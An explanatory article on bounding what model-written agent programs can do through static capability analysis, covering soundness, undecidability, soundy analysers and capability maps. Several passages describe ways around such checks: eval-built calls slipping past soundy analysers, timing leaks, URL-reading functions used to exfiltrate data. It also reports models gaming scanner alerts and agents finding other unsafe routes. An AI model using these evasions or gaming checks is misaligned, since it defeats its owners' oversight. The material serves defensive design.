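# Checking Generated Programs Before They Run: How Static Analysis Bounds What a Program Can Do

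## Programs written by a model, and the idea of checking them first

Static analysis examines a program without running it. Compilers use it to find type errors, and security teams use it to look for flaws. Engineers can also use it to work out, before a program runs, which privileged operations it could perform, such as reading files, opening network connections, or starting other programs. The result is an upper limit on the program's behaviour.

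Such limits have become useful because of AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search, read files, send messages or change records. Many agents now act by writing short programs that call those tools, and often no one reads the program before it runs. The program may be bad because the model made a mistake, or because someone planted instructions in a web page or file that the model read, an attack called prompt injection. A checker can compute the upper limit on what the program could do, compare it with what the agent's owner allows, and stop a bad program before its first operation.

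### From single tool calls to programs

In the older arrangement, the model outputs a small structured object, usually in JSON, that names one tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then outputs the next request. In "code mode", as *RubricRefine* (2026) defines it, the model instead outputs executable code as its action. That code can call several tools, branch on their results, keep intermediate values and compute new ones.

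*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) traces the idea to PAL and Program-of-Thoughts, two methods that had models write Python to solve arithmetic and symbolic problems. A 2024 system, CodeAct, extended it from reasoning to an agent's actions. Vendors then adopted it. In September 2025, Cloudflare's *Code Mode* described turning tools into a TypeScript interface and having the model write code that calls it. Anthropic published a similar design that November, and OpenAI added one with its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, according to the forum post *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*.

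Lower cost is a large part of the appeal of having a model call tools from code. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. A model that makes each call separately needs 20 round trips and takes in thousands of expense lines. If it writes a script instead, the script does the lookups and returns only the employees who overspent. The saving depends on the task. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, Anthropic found that using code left scores unchanged and cost about 8% more.

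The accuracy results are more mixed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared code with JSON calls on 309 tasks and 14 models, using stand-in tools that only recorded their arguments. Code matched or beat JSON on 11 models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, largely because they wrote line breaks as literal escape characters and produced scripts that would not parse. Patel and colleagues still describe JSON calls as the dominant interface in deployed systems.

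As a compromise, the model could write a structured plan that explicitly lists calls, arguments and dependencies. This would be much easier to check than a program, but it seems to work less well. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports that when a web agent switched from detailed JSON plans to generated programs, task success rose on all four test sites, by 28.0 percentage points on a shop's administration pages and by 1.9 points on Postmill, a forum. The large gains came where tasks required paging through results, filtering them and building nested requests, which are hard to express as a list of calls.

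Programs make permission harder to manage. With single calls, an application can look at each request and ask a person about the risky ones. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls by default for writes and other sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". Checking a program before it runs is one way to set that boundary for the whole program. This is possible because the model writes out its steps in advance. Carey's *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post, says the code "acts as a compact plan".

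### The invoice program

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the invoices in a folder and save the total. Each file holds one amount. The agent writes this:

```python
def load():
    return [float(read_file(p)) for p in list_dir("invoices/")]

def total(amounts):
    return sum(amounts)

def log(text):
    post("metrics.example", len(text))

def save(value):
    text = str(value)
    write_file("out/summary.txt", text)
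    log(text)

save(total(load()))
```

The user's policy lets the program read the folder `invoices/` and write to the folder `out/`, but not use the network. The program breaks this policy, though neither the last line nor the names of the functions it calls reveal the violation. `save` writes the file and then calls `log`, which sends the length of the text to a metrics address. The policy forbids this even though very little information leaves the machine.

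The table gives the vocabulary for describing this case.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax tree | The program's text, parsed into nested parts | The last line is a call to `save` containing a call to `total` containing a call to `load` |
| Call graph | A record of which functions may call which others | `save` calls `log`, and `log` calls `post` |
| Effect | Any interaction of a computation with the world outside its own values | `write_file` changes the disk; `sum` has no effect |
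| Capability | A class of privileged operation that a program could perform | Sending network data |
| Object capability | An unforgeable program value that code must hold in order to use a resource | A handle for `out/`, if `save` could write only through that handle |
| Grant | The capabilities, with any limits on their arguments, that a policy allows one program | Read `invoices/`, write `out/` |
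| Bound | A set of capabilities, computed before execution and meant to contain everything the program could do | Read files, write files, send network data |
| False alarm | Rejection of a program that would have stayed within its grant | Rejecting a version that calls `log` only when a debug setting is on, although it never is |
| Miss | Acceptance of a program that can exceed its grant | Accepting a version that assembles the name `post` from pieces at run time and calls the result |

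Here, "capability" means a privileged operation that code accesses, not a model's skill. This follows Google's (2023) announcement of Capslock, a tool that reports what software packages can do. Programming-language researchers often mean object capabilities instead. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines an object capability as an ordinary unforgeable value, such as a file handle or a network socket, that authorises a specific effect or resource. The invoice program uses no object capabilities. Any line in it can call `post` by name, so a checker has to search for such calls.

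### Between generation and execution

The check starts once the model finishes writing. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, and if parsing fails, the program does not run. The analyser then collects the function definitions and calls from the tree and builds the call graph. For library functions, it needs a capability map, a table of the capabilities each function uses: `list_dir` and `read_file` read files, `write_file` writes them, and `post` sends data over the network.

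From there the analyser can work upwards. `log` calls `post`, so its set is {network}. `save` writes and also calls `log`, so its set is {write, network}. `load` has {read} and `total` has the empty set. The last line calls `load`, `total` and `save`, so the bound for the whole program is {read, write, network}. The grant doesn't include network, so the checker rejects the program. It can also report the call path from the last line through `save` and `log` to `post`.

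Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, describes the comparison using sets, for scripts packaged with instructions for an agent. *E* is everything the program could do on any input, *B* is the bound, and *G* is the grant. The analysis has to ensure that *E* ⊆ *B*, and the checker then tests whether *B* ⊆ *G*. If both hold, then *E* ⊆ *G*, so the program cannot exceed its grant. Since no procedure can work out *E* exactly for every program, *B* will sometimes be too large, which causes false alarms.

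When the checker rejects a program, it can send the error back to the model, which tries again. If the model deletes the line `log(text)`, the bound shrinks to {read, write}. Both folder names appear in the program as constants and match the grant, so the new version runs. If the metrics are needed, someone authorized to widen the grant can do that instead.

LACUNA, which Zhao and colleagues built at EPFL in Lausanne, works this way, using the compiler for the Scala programming language as its checker. A program prompts the model for code that must produce a value of a stated type. The compiler checks the code where it will run, with the variables and tools available there. If the check fails, LACUNA adds the compiler's messages to the next prompt and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the request fails with the final error.

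A rejected program never runs, even in part. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model must write code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and returns the new balance as a number. The generated code subtracts correctly but returns a sentence, so the compiler rejects the whole program and the balance stays at 100. A system that checks each operation as it comes up would have allowed the subtraction and failed afterwards, leaving a bank transfer half finished. With the invoice program, the same system would write `out/summary.txt` and then block the call to `post`, which would be harmless because it only leaves behind a summary file.

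In LACUNA's tests, the compiler rejected 8.6% of generated programs on a research benchmark and 22.4% on a retail customer-service benchmark, both with the same model. With a weaker model, rejections reached 89% on telecom tasks. The compiler rejects misspelt names as well as forbidden operations, so these figures mostly measure how well a model writes Scala, not how often it attempts a forbidden operation.

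The effect on task success is less settled. Zhao and colleagues call LACUNA's 76.0% success across four customer-service domains "on par" with an agent that uses ordinary tool calls, but that agent scored 90.0% in their own results. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report better results for an earlier system from the same group. On two domains of the same benchmark, checked Scala code beat tool calls by 0.8 to 3.7 points for all three models tested, and at most 7.93% of programs needed another try. So checking does not have to reduce performance, though it did in one of the two systems.

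The method does not depend on who wrote the program, so decades of work on compilers and program analysis can be applied to programs written by a model. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) proves a version of this for a small formal language, showing that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds when agents write parts of the program while it runs. Most current protection for agents acts later than static analysis, though. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies, sorted them by whether checking happens before, during or after execution, and found that monitoring during execution was the most mature way to enforce safety rules.

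### Why a bug scanner does not supply a bound

Many companies already run static analysers on their code, but most of these tools look for bugs, and the invoice program has none in the usual sense. It adds the amounts correctly, writes the file to the right place and uses `post` as intended, yet it exceeds its grant. A version of `total` that skipped the last invoice would be wrong but would stay entirely within the grant. Odersky and colleagues therefore treat the correctness of an agent's results as separate from the safety of its operations.

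Google makes the same distinction for software packages, arguing that tracking known vulnerabilities does not fully show whether a package is safe to use. A data analysis package should not need network access, even if it has no reported flaws. The documentation of git-pkgs' *capcheck* (2026), a tool built on Capslock, compares it with an existing scanner for Go. The scanner reports that a package has a published vulnerability, while capcheck reports that a package has gained a capability, such as opening a socket.

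Bug scanners also lack a statement of what a program is allowed to do. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, found that rule-based analysers catch bugs with a recurring shape in the code, such as a file path built from user input without a check. They struggle when correctness depends on an intended access policy or on who owns a resource, because faulty code looks the same as correct code until someone supplies the intent. A grant records that intent, and without one an analyser has no basis for flagging `post`.

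*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much such scanners miss. The study had three models write Python programs and ran two widely used analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on them. On the SecEvalPlus benchmark, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of those insecure programs.

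On another benchmark, RiskyPy, the analysers flagged a far higher share of the insecure programs, 80% to 94%. However, RiskyPy includes only tasks on which Semgrep or Bandit had flagged a model's solution. The analysers also flagged most of the secure programs, and 39% to 52% of the working programs they flagged were judged safe.

The 5% figure shows how little a clean report from a bug scanner means. The scanner checks for known bad patterns and passes everything else. A bound has to account for every operation the program can reach, whether or not anyone has listed it as dangerous, so an analyser that cannot determine what a call does must assume the worst or reject the program. The figure is not an estimate of how many forbidden operations a capability checker would miss, because many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern in the code that a rule could match, and Lunghi and colleagues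 did not test capability checkers.

Lunghi and colleagues also fed the alerts back to the models, which is relevant to the retry step. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons of an analyser-guided method with unguided generation, but the independent security judgement confirmed a significant gain in only two. The models had learned to satisfy the scanner more than to write secure code. On a third benchmark, the task required a server to accept outside connections, and a Semgrep rule flagged the setting that allowed them. The models removed that setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority. A capability checker with too narrow a grant could well have the same effect. The model would drop the forbidden operation, and the program would pass the check but no longer do the user's job.

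## What a static bound proves and what it cannot

No checker for an ordinary programming language can work out exactly what every program can do, accept every program that stays within its grant and reject all the others. This limit is mathematical, so faster computers and cleverer analysers will not remove it. Practical checkers instead compute a bound that may be too large, so they sometimes raise false alarms, rejecting programs that would have stayed within their grant.

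### Why no checker can be exact

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property. The result covers any property that depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Checking whether a program's text contains the word `post` is easy because it only requires reading the text, but whether the program will ever send network data depends on its behaviour, so no method can decide it for every program.

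Rice's theorem concerns the values that programs compute, but the same conclusion for network data follows directly from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose someone had written a checker, `sends_data`, that always finished and always reported correctly whether a program would send network data. Choose any program `m` and any input `w`, and give the checker this:

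```python
simulate(m, w)
post("metrics.example", 1)
```

Here `simulate` interprets `m` step by step and keeps `m`'s own operations from reaching the outside world. The second line, which sends data, runs exactly when `m` stops on `w`, so the checker's answer about these two lines also settles whether `m` stops on `w`. This works for every `m` and `w`, so `sends_data` would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

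In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies the same construction to a gatekeeper that reviews programs written by an AI assistant. The paper adds the example of a program that checks the even numbers above 2 and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is harmless exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps without a violation would not show that it is harmless. If it ever performed the forbidden operation, a recording of that run would prove the violation, but no kind of checkable evidence can clear every harmless program.

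Requiring programs to always finish doesn't help. Rice proved the same theorem for functions that return a result on every input. For example, a variant of the Goldbach program could take one even number, test it, and send data if the test fails. This program always finishes, but deciding whether any input would make it send data still requires settling the conjecture.

Real computers have finite memory, which changes the theory. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that an agent's safety becomes decidable once its context, values and running time are all limited. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, and researchers believe such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Pérez-Acle gets a similar result for a time limit alone. Any checker that is always correct must run for nearly the whole limit on some program, so checking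 that program saves little time over running it.

Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with programs built to defeat the checker, and found that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs, not typical ones. Rice had already remarked that special methods will exist for particular functions. The invoice program isn't hard to analyse. But prompt injection lets an attacker influence what a model writes, so the designer of a checker for agents can't assume that programs will be typical.

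Franco and Gershenson correctly conclude that guardrails, allowlists and certificates can only give imperfect safety. However, the theorems do not imply that a checker must both accept some bad programs and reject some good ones. For example, a checker that rejects everything never accepts a bad program. Pérez-Acle ends with a more useful version, in which a gatekeeper can use a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, with no guarantee about the rest.

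### Computing a superset

Møller and Schwartzbach write in *Static Program Analysis* that automated reasoning about software generally has to involve approximation. The standard theory of how to approximate safely is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. An abstract interpreter works through a program using descriptions in place of actual values. For a capability checker, the description of a piece of code is the set of capabilities that code might use.

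With three capabilities (read, write and network) there are eight possible sets, from the empty set to the full one. Inclusion puts them in a partial order, and any two of them have a smallest set that contains both, called their join. An order with joins of this kind, and with matching largest common subsets, is a lattice. Here the join is simply the union. The analyser then needs one rule for each construct in the language:

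- A call to a library function gets the set listed in the capability map.
- Two statements in a row get the union of their sets.
- A branch gets the union of the sets for its condition and both of its arms: *B*(if *c* then *s* else *t*) = *B*(*c*) ∪ *B*(*s*) ∪ *B*(*t*).
- A loop gets the union of the sets for its condition and its body, however many times the body runs.

The analysis is sound if *E*(*p*) ⊆ *B*(*p*) for every program *p* in the language, where *E*(*p*) is everything *p* could do on any input. The proof takes one rule at a time. Running a branch evaluates the condition and takes one arm, so everything it does lies inside the union of the sets for the condition and both arms. Running a loop repeats the body, and each repetition stays inside the body's set. If every rule covers its construct, the bound covers any program built from those constructs.

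The analysis also finishes even when the program would run forever, because it reads the program's text without running it. For the two-line program above, it reports network without checking whether `m` stops.

A sound bound can prove that a program will never do something, but not that it will. If the bound omits network access, the program cannot send network data on any input. If network access is in the bound, the program might still never send any.

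The proof depends on knowing exactly what each construct does. Møller's *Static Program Analysis Part 11* therefore lists a precise definition of the language's semantics as a requirement. In Python, for example, the line `if x:` calls `x`'s `__bool__` method when `x` is an object that has its own, and that method could send data. A rule for branches that ignored this call would look reasonable but make the analyser unsound.

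People who come from testing can also misread the word "sound". In a talk, Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out that a dynamic analysis, which observes running programs, is usually called sound if it warns only of true bugs, whereas a static analysis is sound if it catches all of them.

### How a false alarm arises

Suppose the model rewrites `save` so that it calls `log` only under a condition:

```python
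def save(value):
    text = str(value)
    write_file("out/summary.txt", text)
    if len(text) < 0:
        log(text)
```

No text has a negative length, so the program never calls `log`. It only reads and writes, which the grant allows. But the analyser joins the two outcomes of the branch, which are the empty set if the program skips the call and {network} if it makes the call. The bound is therefore the same as for the original program, and the checker rejects a program that would have stayed within its grant.

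A more precise analyser could avoid this alarm by tracking ranges of numbers as well as capabilities. Since `len` never returns a negative number, the analyser could rule out the condition and leave out the call to `log`. But if the condition were `n * n % 4 == 3`, where `n` is the length of the text, range tracking would show only that the remainder is between 0 and 3, and the analyser would raise the alarm again. This branch can't run either, because the square of a whole number always leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4. Someone could add a rule for squares and then more rules for other cases, but by the halting argument, no list of such rules can be complete.

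False alarms are often manageable. *Abstract Interpretation*, a page by Patrick Cousot, notes that engineers have built industrial analysers with very few or no false alarms, each for a specific family of properties and programs. An agent's short scripts could well be such a family. When a model wrote the program, it can often delete the dead branch that caused the alarm and try again.

It would be a mistake to let the model dismiss the alarm by argument, because its explanation cannot establish that the alarm is false. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) explains that one execution is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing a warning amounts to claiming that no execution can trigger it.

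EVIDENT, the system described there, limits the model to picking out the relevant code and writing a harness, a small program that sets up the inputs and runs that code. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyser for C, then examines the result. A bad harness might exclude the inputs that cause the error, so EVIDENT restricts how the harness sets its inputs and compares the harness with the data flow in the original warning. The system rediscovered a confirmed vulnerability that both model-based filtering and human reviewers had overlooked.

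### Requirements that a set of capabilities cannot express

A capability bound answers questions of the form "could this program ever do X?" Users care about other things as well.

| Requirement | Example | What would reveal a violation | What could establish it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does X | Never sends network data | One run, up to the first call to `post` | A sound bound without network |
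| Does X only after Y | Writes the summary only after reading the folder | One run, up to a write with no earlier read | An analysis that keeps track of order |
| Eventually does Z | Eventually saves a total | No finite part of a run | A proof that every loop ends and no error skips the write |
| Output does not depend on the secret | What goes to the metrics address is the same whatever the invoices say | A comparison of two runs | An analysis of which data can influence `post` |

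"Never" and "only after" are both safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up in a finite part of a single run. The bound {read, write} cannot establish that reading comes first, because a set has no order, but an analyser can recover the order by tracking a little more information.

It is harder to check that a program will eventually do something. A program that has not saved a total after an hour may still save it in the next minute. Including `write` in the bound means only that a write is possible. Pérez-Acle considers the general requirement that a program must answer every request, and proves that no procedure can confirm all the programs that meet it, or all the programs that fail it.

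The requirement about secrets compares runs with one another. In the original invoice program, `log` sends a metrics service the number of characters in the total when written as text, which is 4 for a total of 99.5 and 6 for 1204.5. A reviewer has to compare the two runs to see that this number depends on the invoices and that an outsider can learn from it roughly how large the total is.

Pérez-Acle finds that even watching both runs side by side cannot always confirm a leak or rule one out. If one run has sent a number and the other has sent nothing yet, the second may still send the same number. A static checker can still reject any program in which invoice data might reach `post`, though some of those rejections will be false alarms.

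### What analysis, monitoring and rewriting can each enforce

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) classifies the policies that static analysis, execution monitors and program rewriters can each enforce. An execution monitor watches the program run and steps in when the next operation would break the policy. A program rewriter changes the program before it runs so that it cannot break the policy. In the paper's model, a static analysis must always reach an answer, accepting every program that complies with the policy and rejecting every program that does not.

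Static analysis can enforce exactly the decidable properties. One example is "terminates within 100 steps". A program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, and there are finitely many symbols, so the analyser can simulate the program on every possible input of that length. "Eventually terminates" is undecidable, so no static analysis can enforce it exactly.

Monitors can enforce more policies than static analysis can. For example, a policy might forbid a program from writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the boot sector. No analyser can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will comply, by the same argument as for network data. A monitor can instead intervene when the program is about to write to one of those cells. Monitors can also enforce any policy that static analysis can, because a monitor with the same information could run the analysis as soon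 as the program loads.

Rewriting a program can enforce some policies that neither static analysis nor monitoring can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and untrusted programs must behave exactly as they would if the file were not there. A monitor cannot enforce this, because that would require comparing the actual run with a run that never happened. A rewriter can replace the operation that lists the directory with one that omits the file. This stops programs from reacting to the file and does not change the behavior of those that would have ignored it, so nobody has to determine in advance which programs would react.

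Rewriting has limits too. Hamlen and colleagues show that no rewriter can enforce the policy "halts on at least one input" if it must also keep every compliant program halting on the same inputs as before. They also correct an earlier account that overstated what monitors can enforce. Suppose a service reassigns a resource once a program declares that it is finished with it, and cannot take the resource back. The policy is that such declarations must be true. A monitor detects a false declaration only when the program uses the resource again, and by then the service may have given it to someone else. Hamlen and colleagues conclude that a monitor can enforce a policy only if a finite search can find every violation and a rewriter could also enforce the policy.

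Static analysis is the weakest method in this comparison, which considers only exact enforcement. A static analyser can prevent every violation of an undecidable policy by enforcing a stricter one that it can decide. For example, if it accepts only programs that terminate within 100 steps, no accepted program runs forever, but it also rejects good programs that need 101. Similarly, when the user wants a program that never sends data, a checker that enforces a capability bound requires one with no possible path to a function that sends data.

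### What a correct bound leaves open

A program can still do harm when its bound is sound and fits inside the grant. The invoice program is allowed to write to `out/`, so it can overwrite last month's summary with an empty file. If another service publishes everything in `out/`, the program can expose the invoices by copying them there. Narrower grants help, but an agent can look for other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a runtime check blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. That check judged one action at a time, but a static grant that leaves another unsafe route open has the same weakness.

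The results may also be wrong. The bound limits which operations a program performs but not the numbers it writes, so a program that writes a summary with a false total can still pass the check.

Information can escape through timing. Suppose `save` did this:

```python
sleep(int(value) % 10)
write_file("out/summary.txt", str(value))
```

Another program on the machine may be unable to open the file but able to see when the script started and when the file changed. From those two times, it can learn the last whole digit of the total. The bound is still {read, write}. Listing `sleep` as a capability would not close the channel, since a loop that counts to a large number also takes time. Formal guarantees of secrecy often leave out timing as well. Pérez-Acle's definition, for example, covers which values a program publishes and in what order, but not when it publishes them.

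Finally, the bound is only as reliable as the trusted base, which consists of the checker, the compiler, the runtime and the capability map. Checkers have bugs, like other software, and a wrong entry in the map is enough to cause a miss even when the analysis is perfect. For example, some real functions for reading files also accept web addresses. If `read_file` were one of them and the map listed it only under read, a program could send the total to a site's owner by putting it in a web address and "reading" that address. The checker would report {read} and let the program through. The soundness proof would still be valid, but it would rest on a false assumption about what `read_file` can do.

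### Analysers that are sound except where they are not

So far, "sound" has meant that a bound covers the whole language. Most tools called sound offer a weaker guarantee. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) wrote in their manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, that every realistic whole-program analyser they knew of made unsound choices on purpose. They excluded type systems from this claim, but mentioned that TypeScript's is also unsound.

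"In Defense of Soundiness" proposed the word "soundy" for tools that handle most of a language soundly but deliberately skip a few difficult features. In JavaScript, the usual example is `eval`, which runs a piece of text as code. A tool that can't work out the text in advance may treat `eval` as if it did nothing. Java tools commonly skip reflection, which lets a program look up functions by name while running, and this can hide much of a codebase from the analysis. Tools for C may skip some effects of pointer arithmetic.

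The makers of these tools know how to handle such features soundly. They could assume that `eval` may do anything. But the results would become so imprecise that they would be useless, and tracking so many possibilities would often make the analysis too slow. Python has `eval` too, and the choice looks like this in the invoice program:

```python
eval("po" + "st")("metrics.example", 4)
```

A sound analyser that can't resolve the text adds every capability to the bound, so the checker rejects the program. A soundy analyser may ignore the line and report {read, write}, which lets the program send its data.

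Livshits and colleagues count security analyses among the uses that can tolerate unsoundness. Unsoundness is reasonable in a scanner that helps a human reviewer, where skipping a language feature means missing some bugs. It is a poor fit for a checker that decides alone whether a program runs, because an attacker who can influence the program can choose a feature that the analyser ignores.

A checker for generated code can also reject any script that uses `eval`, since a model writing a new 20-line script seldom needs it. Those tools did not have this option because they had to analyse existing software, and the manifesto notes that hardly any large JavaScript program avoids `eval` entirely. Smaragdakis, one of the manifesto's authors, warned in his talk that analyses that are sound for a restricted version of a language are typically not sound for the full one. A checker avoids this problem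 if it accepts only the restricted version.

The manifesto asks researchers to state what their tools skip and to measure how much it matters. Someone choosing an analyser as a gate for agents can put the same demands to its makers:

- Which language features does the analyser not model, and what happens when a program uses one? Rejecting the program or assuming the worst keeps the bound sound. Ignoring the feature does not.
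- How common are those features in the programs it will check? A tool that is "sound modulo eval" offers little if most of the programs use `eval`.
- Has anyone compared its bounds with what programs did when they ran? A single operation outside the bound proves that something is wrong, though finding none does not prove the reverse.
- What does it do when it runs out of time or memory? A partial result is not a bound, so the program should not run.
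- Where do the entries in the capability map come from? *ACaM* (2026), a system that works out what an agent's tools can do, lets static analysis settle every fact it can and asks a language model only about the rest. It then reruns the analysis after each model call, so that no answer from the model can weaken a fact already established from the code. The entries that the model supplied are still judgements, and a buyer should be able to see which ones they are.

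## Writing the policy: which operations count and who may use them

A checker needs two documents, the capability map and the grant, which it cannot derive from the program. An error in either can defeat a sound analysis, as with the map entry for `read_file` above.

### Building a capability map

The map's author starts by listing every way that code can observe or change the world outside its own values, including standard library functions, the agent's tools, and system calls (requests to the operating system's kernel). The author then assigns each one a class. A function whose code the analyser can read doesn't need an entry, because the analyser can work out its capabilities from the calls inside it. A function in native code or on another company's server does need one, because the entry is the analyser's only information about what the function can do.

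Capslock, Google's tool for packages in the Go language, shows what such a map looks like. These are its classes as Google defined them in May 2024:

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| FILES | Reading or changing files, directories, links, file permissions and ownership |
| NETWORK | Connecting to other hosts or local sockets, and listening for connections |
| EXEC | Starting other programs |
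| READ_SYSTEM_STATE | Reading environment variables, network interfaces or process details |
| MODIFY_SYSTEM_STATE | Changing environment variables, the working directory or signal handling |
| RUNTIME | Reading or changing sensitive parts of the Go runtime, such as the garbage collector |
| OPERATING_SYSTEM | Anything in Go's `os` package that has no more specific class |
| SYSTEM_CALLS | Direct system calls, which generally allow a program to run arbitrary code |
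| ARBITRARY_EXECUTION, CGO, UNSAFE_POINTER, REFLECT | Assembler, native code, code that can break Go's type safety, and reflection |
| UNANALYZED | Call paths that Capslock could not analyse effectively |

The last two rows mostly mark places where Capslock cannot follow the code. Giving those places a class prevents readers from assuming that the code there has no capabilities. If a grant leaves out UNANALYZED, a checker that uses this map will reject any program with a path to such a place.

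Capslock assigns classes to whole packages, then overrides them for particular functions. Everything in `os` is OPERATING_SYSTEM by default, but a specific entry moves `os.Chown`, which changes a file's owner, to FILES. If Go's developers add a function to `os`, it stays in OPERATING_SYSTEM until someone classifies it.

An agent's tools need the same kind of default. When the map has no entry for a tool, the checker should put the tool in a class such as "unknown", which no ordinary grant includes. A new tool will then cause false alarms until someone adds an entry, and users will complain. The opposite default would cause misses, which could easily go unnoticed.

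Entries that clear a function are the riskiest. Capslock has two kinds, SAFE and UNSPECIFIED. SAFE stops the analysis at the function, while UNSPECIFIED removes the package's default class but lets the analysis continue into the function. Google gives the example of a small, harmless-looking function that wraps an error in `os/exec`, the package for starting programs. The wrapped error can be of any type, including one whose code uses further capabilities, so Google marks the function UNSPECIFIED. Marking it SAFE would have hidden those capabilities.

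### How finely to divide the operations

Capslock's classes are too coarse for the invoice program. FILES covers both reading and writing, so granting it to let the program read `invoices/` would also let the program alter the invoices. NETWORK is even coarser. If the user granted it to allow the metrics call, the program could also upload every invoice to any server. A grant of "GET requests to `metrics.example`" would exclude other servers, but a GET request, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, can still carry data in its address.

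Broad classes also tend to end up with unrelated powers in them. Linux divides the administrator's powers into classes, also called capabilities, and one of them, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, came to cover so much that the *capabilities(7)* manual page calls it "overloaded". Linux 5.8 moved performance monitoring into its own class, so a monitoring tool no longer needs all the other powers in CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

Fine classes have a disadvantage too, as Au, Zhou and colleagues (2012) found in *PScout* when they compared four versions of Android, Google's phone operating system. Android had one Bluetooth permission for getting information about devices and another for changing settings. In version 2.2, the function that searches for nearby devices required only the second. The next version added a check that Bluetooth was on, which made the function require both. Apps that used the function then had to declare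 another permission, even though its purpose hadn't changed. A single Bluetooth permission would have prevented this, but it would also have let apps that only read device information change settings. Au and colleagues concluded that a permission system cannot have both full stability and least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs.

A policy can reduce this trade-off by using few classes and putting the detail into limits on their arguments. For example, "write files" stays a single class in the map, and the grant adds the limit "under `out/`". The map then changes only when a function's class changes, and each grant can be as narrow as its author likes. However, the checker must be able to establish from the program's text that the arguments stay within those limits, which is harder than finding the class.

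### Working out what a program needs

Permission inference uses an analyser to find which permissions a program needs (the bound, *B*), then compares them with the permissions the program requests or already has (the grant, *G*). The excess is everything in *G* that is not in *B*. If the bound is sound, the program can never use the excess, so removing it breaks nothing. The method can still miss some unneeded permissions, because *B* may include operations that the program never performs.

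Koved, Pistoia and Kershenbaum (2002), in *Access Rights Analysis for Java*, developed the method to replace trial and error in writing policies. Java's security system at the time let code open a file only if a policy granted a matching permission. Developers ran the code until it was refused a permission, added that permission and ran the code again. Their tests rarely covered every path, so either programs failed after release or developers avoided such failures by granting far more permissions than the code needed.

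Koved and colleagues' analyser starts from the points where Java checks a permission and works backwards to every method that can reach them. In their example, class A calls class C to open one file, and class B calls C to open one of two files, chosen at random. The analyser finds that A needs permission for one file. B needs permission for both because either could be chosen, and C also needs both. The analyser then writes a policy file, leaving out any permission that a broader one already implies.

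This was fast enough to be practical even in 2002, when five analyses took between 38 and 170 seconds on an ordinary PC, including one with more than 21,000 classes in scope. The main gap was that the analyser could not always determine an operation's arguments. If a program takes a file name from its user, the analyser can determine that the program needs to read a file but not which one. A later tool from a team that included Pistoia wrote policies for whole libraries in 103 seconds on average. *Access-rights Analysis in the Presence of Subjects* (Centonze, Pistoia and Tripp, 2015) reports that 5% of the tool's findings were false positives and that testing revealed no missing permissions.

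On Android, each app had to declare its permissions, and users had to accept the whole list or not install the app. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) presents Stowaway, an analyser built to find out whether developers asked for more permissions than their apps needed. The researchers first had to map Android's methods to the permissions they require, but the official documentation gave requirements for only 78 methods.

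So Felt and colleagues built the map by experiment. They modified Android to log every permission check, then generated tests that called its functions, eventually running 85% of the functions without errors. To confirm an entry, they ran the test with and without the permission. They found 1,259 protected calls, sixteen times as many as the documentation listed, and six of the 78 documented entries did not match Android's behaviour. One of the six named a permission that does not exist, and five of the 900 apps in the main study requested it. They could not tell whether the documentation or the code was wrong. If the documentation was right, some of the mismatches could be security flaws.

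Stowaway flagged 323 of the 900 apps, or 36%, as having permissions they did not need. Of the flagged apps that the analyser could follow completely, 56% had just one extra permission. Many developers had misunderstood the system. For example, 81% of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily were asking Android's own camera app to take the picture, which requires no permission.

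Felt and colleagues also checked 40 apps by hand. Stowaway had reported 42 unnecessary permissions in them, and three of those reports were wrong, all because of gaps in the map. Two of the three apps ran shell commands that needed a permission, and the third displayed a web page that requested the phone's location. A map for agents could easily have the same gaps, since a script that starts a shell can do whatever the shell can do.

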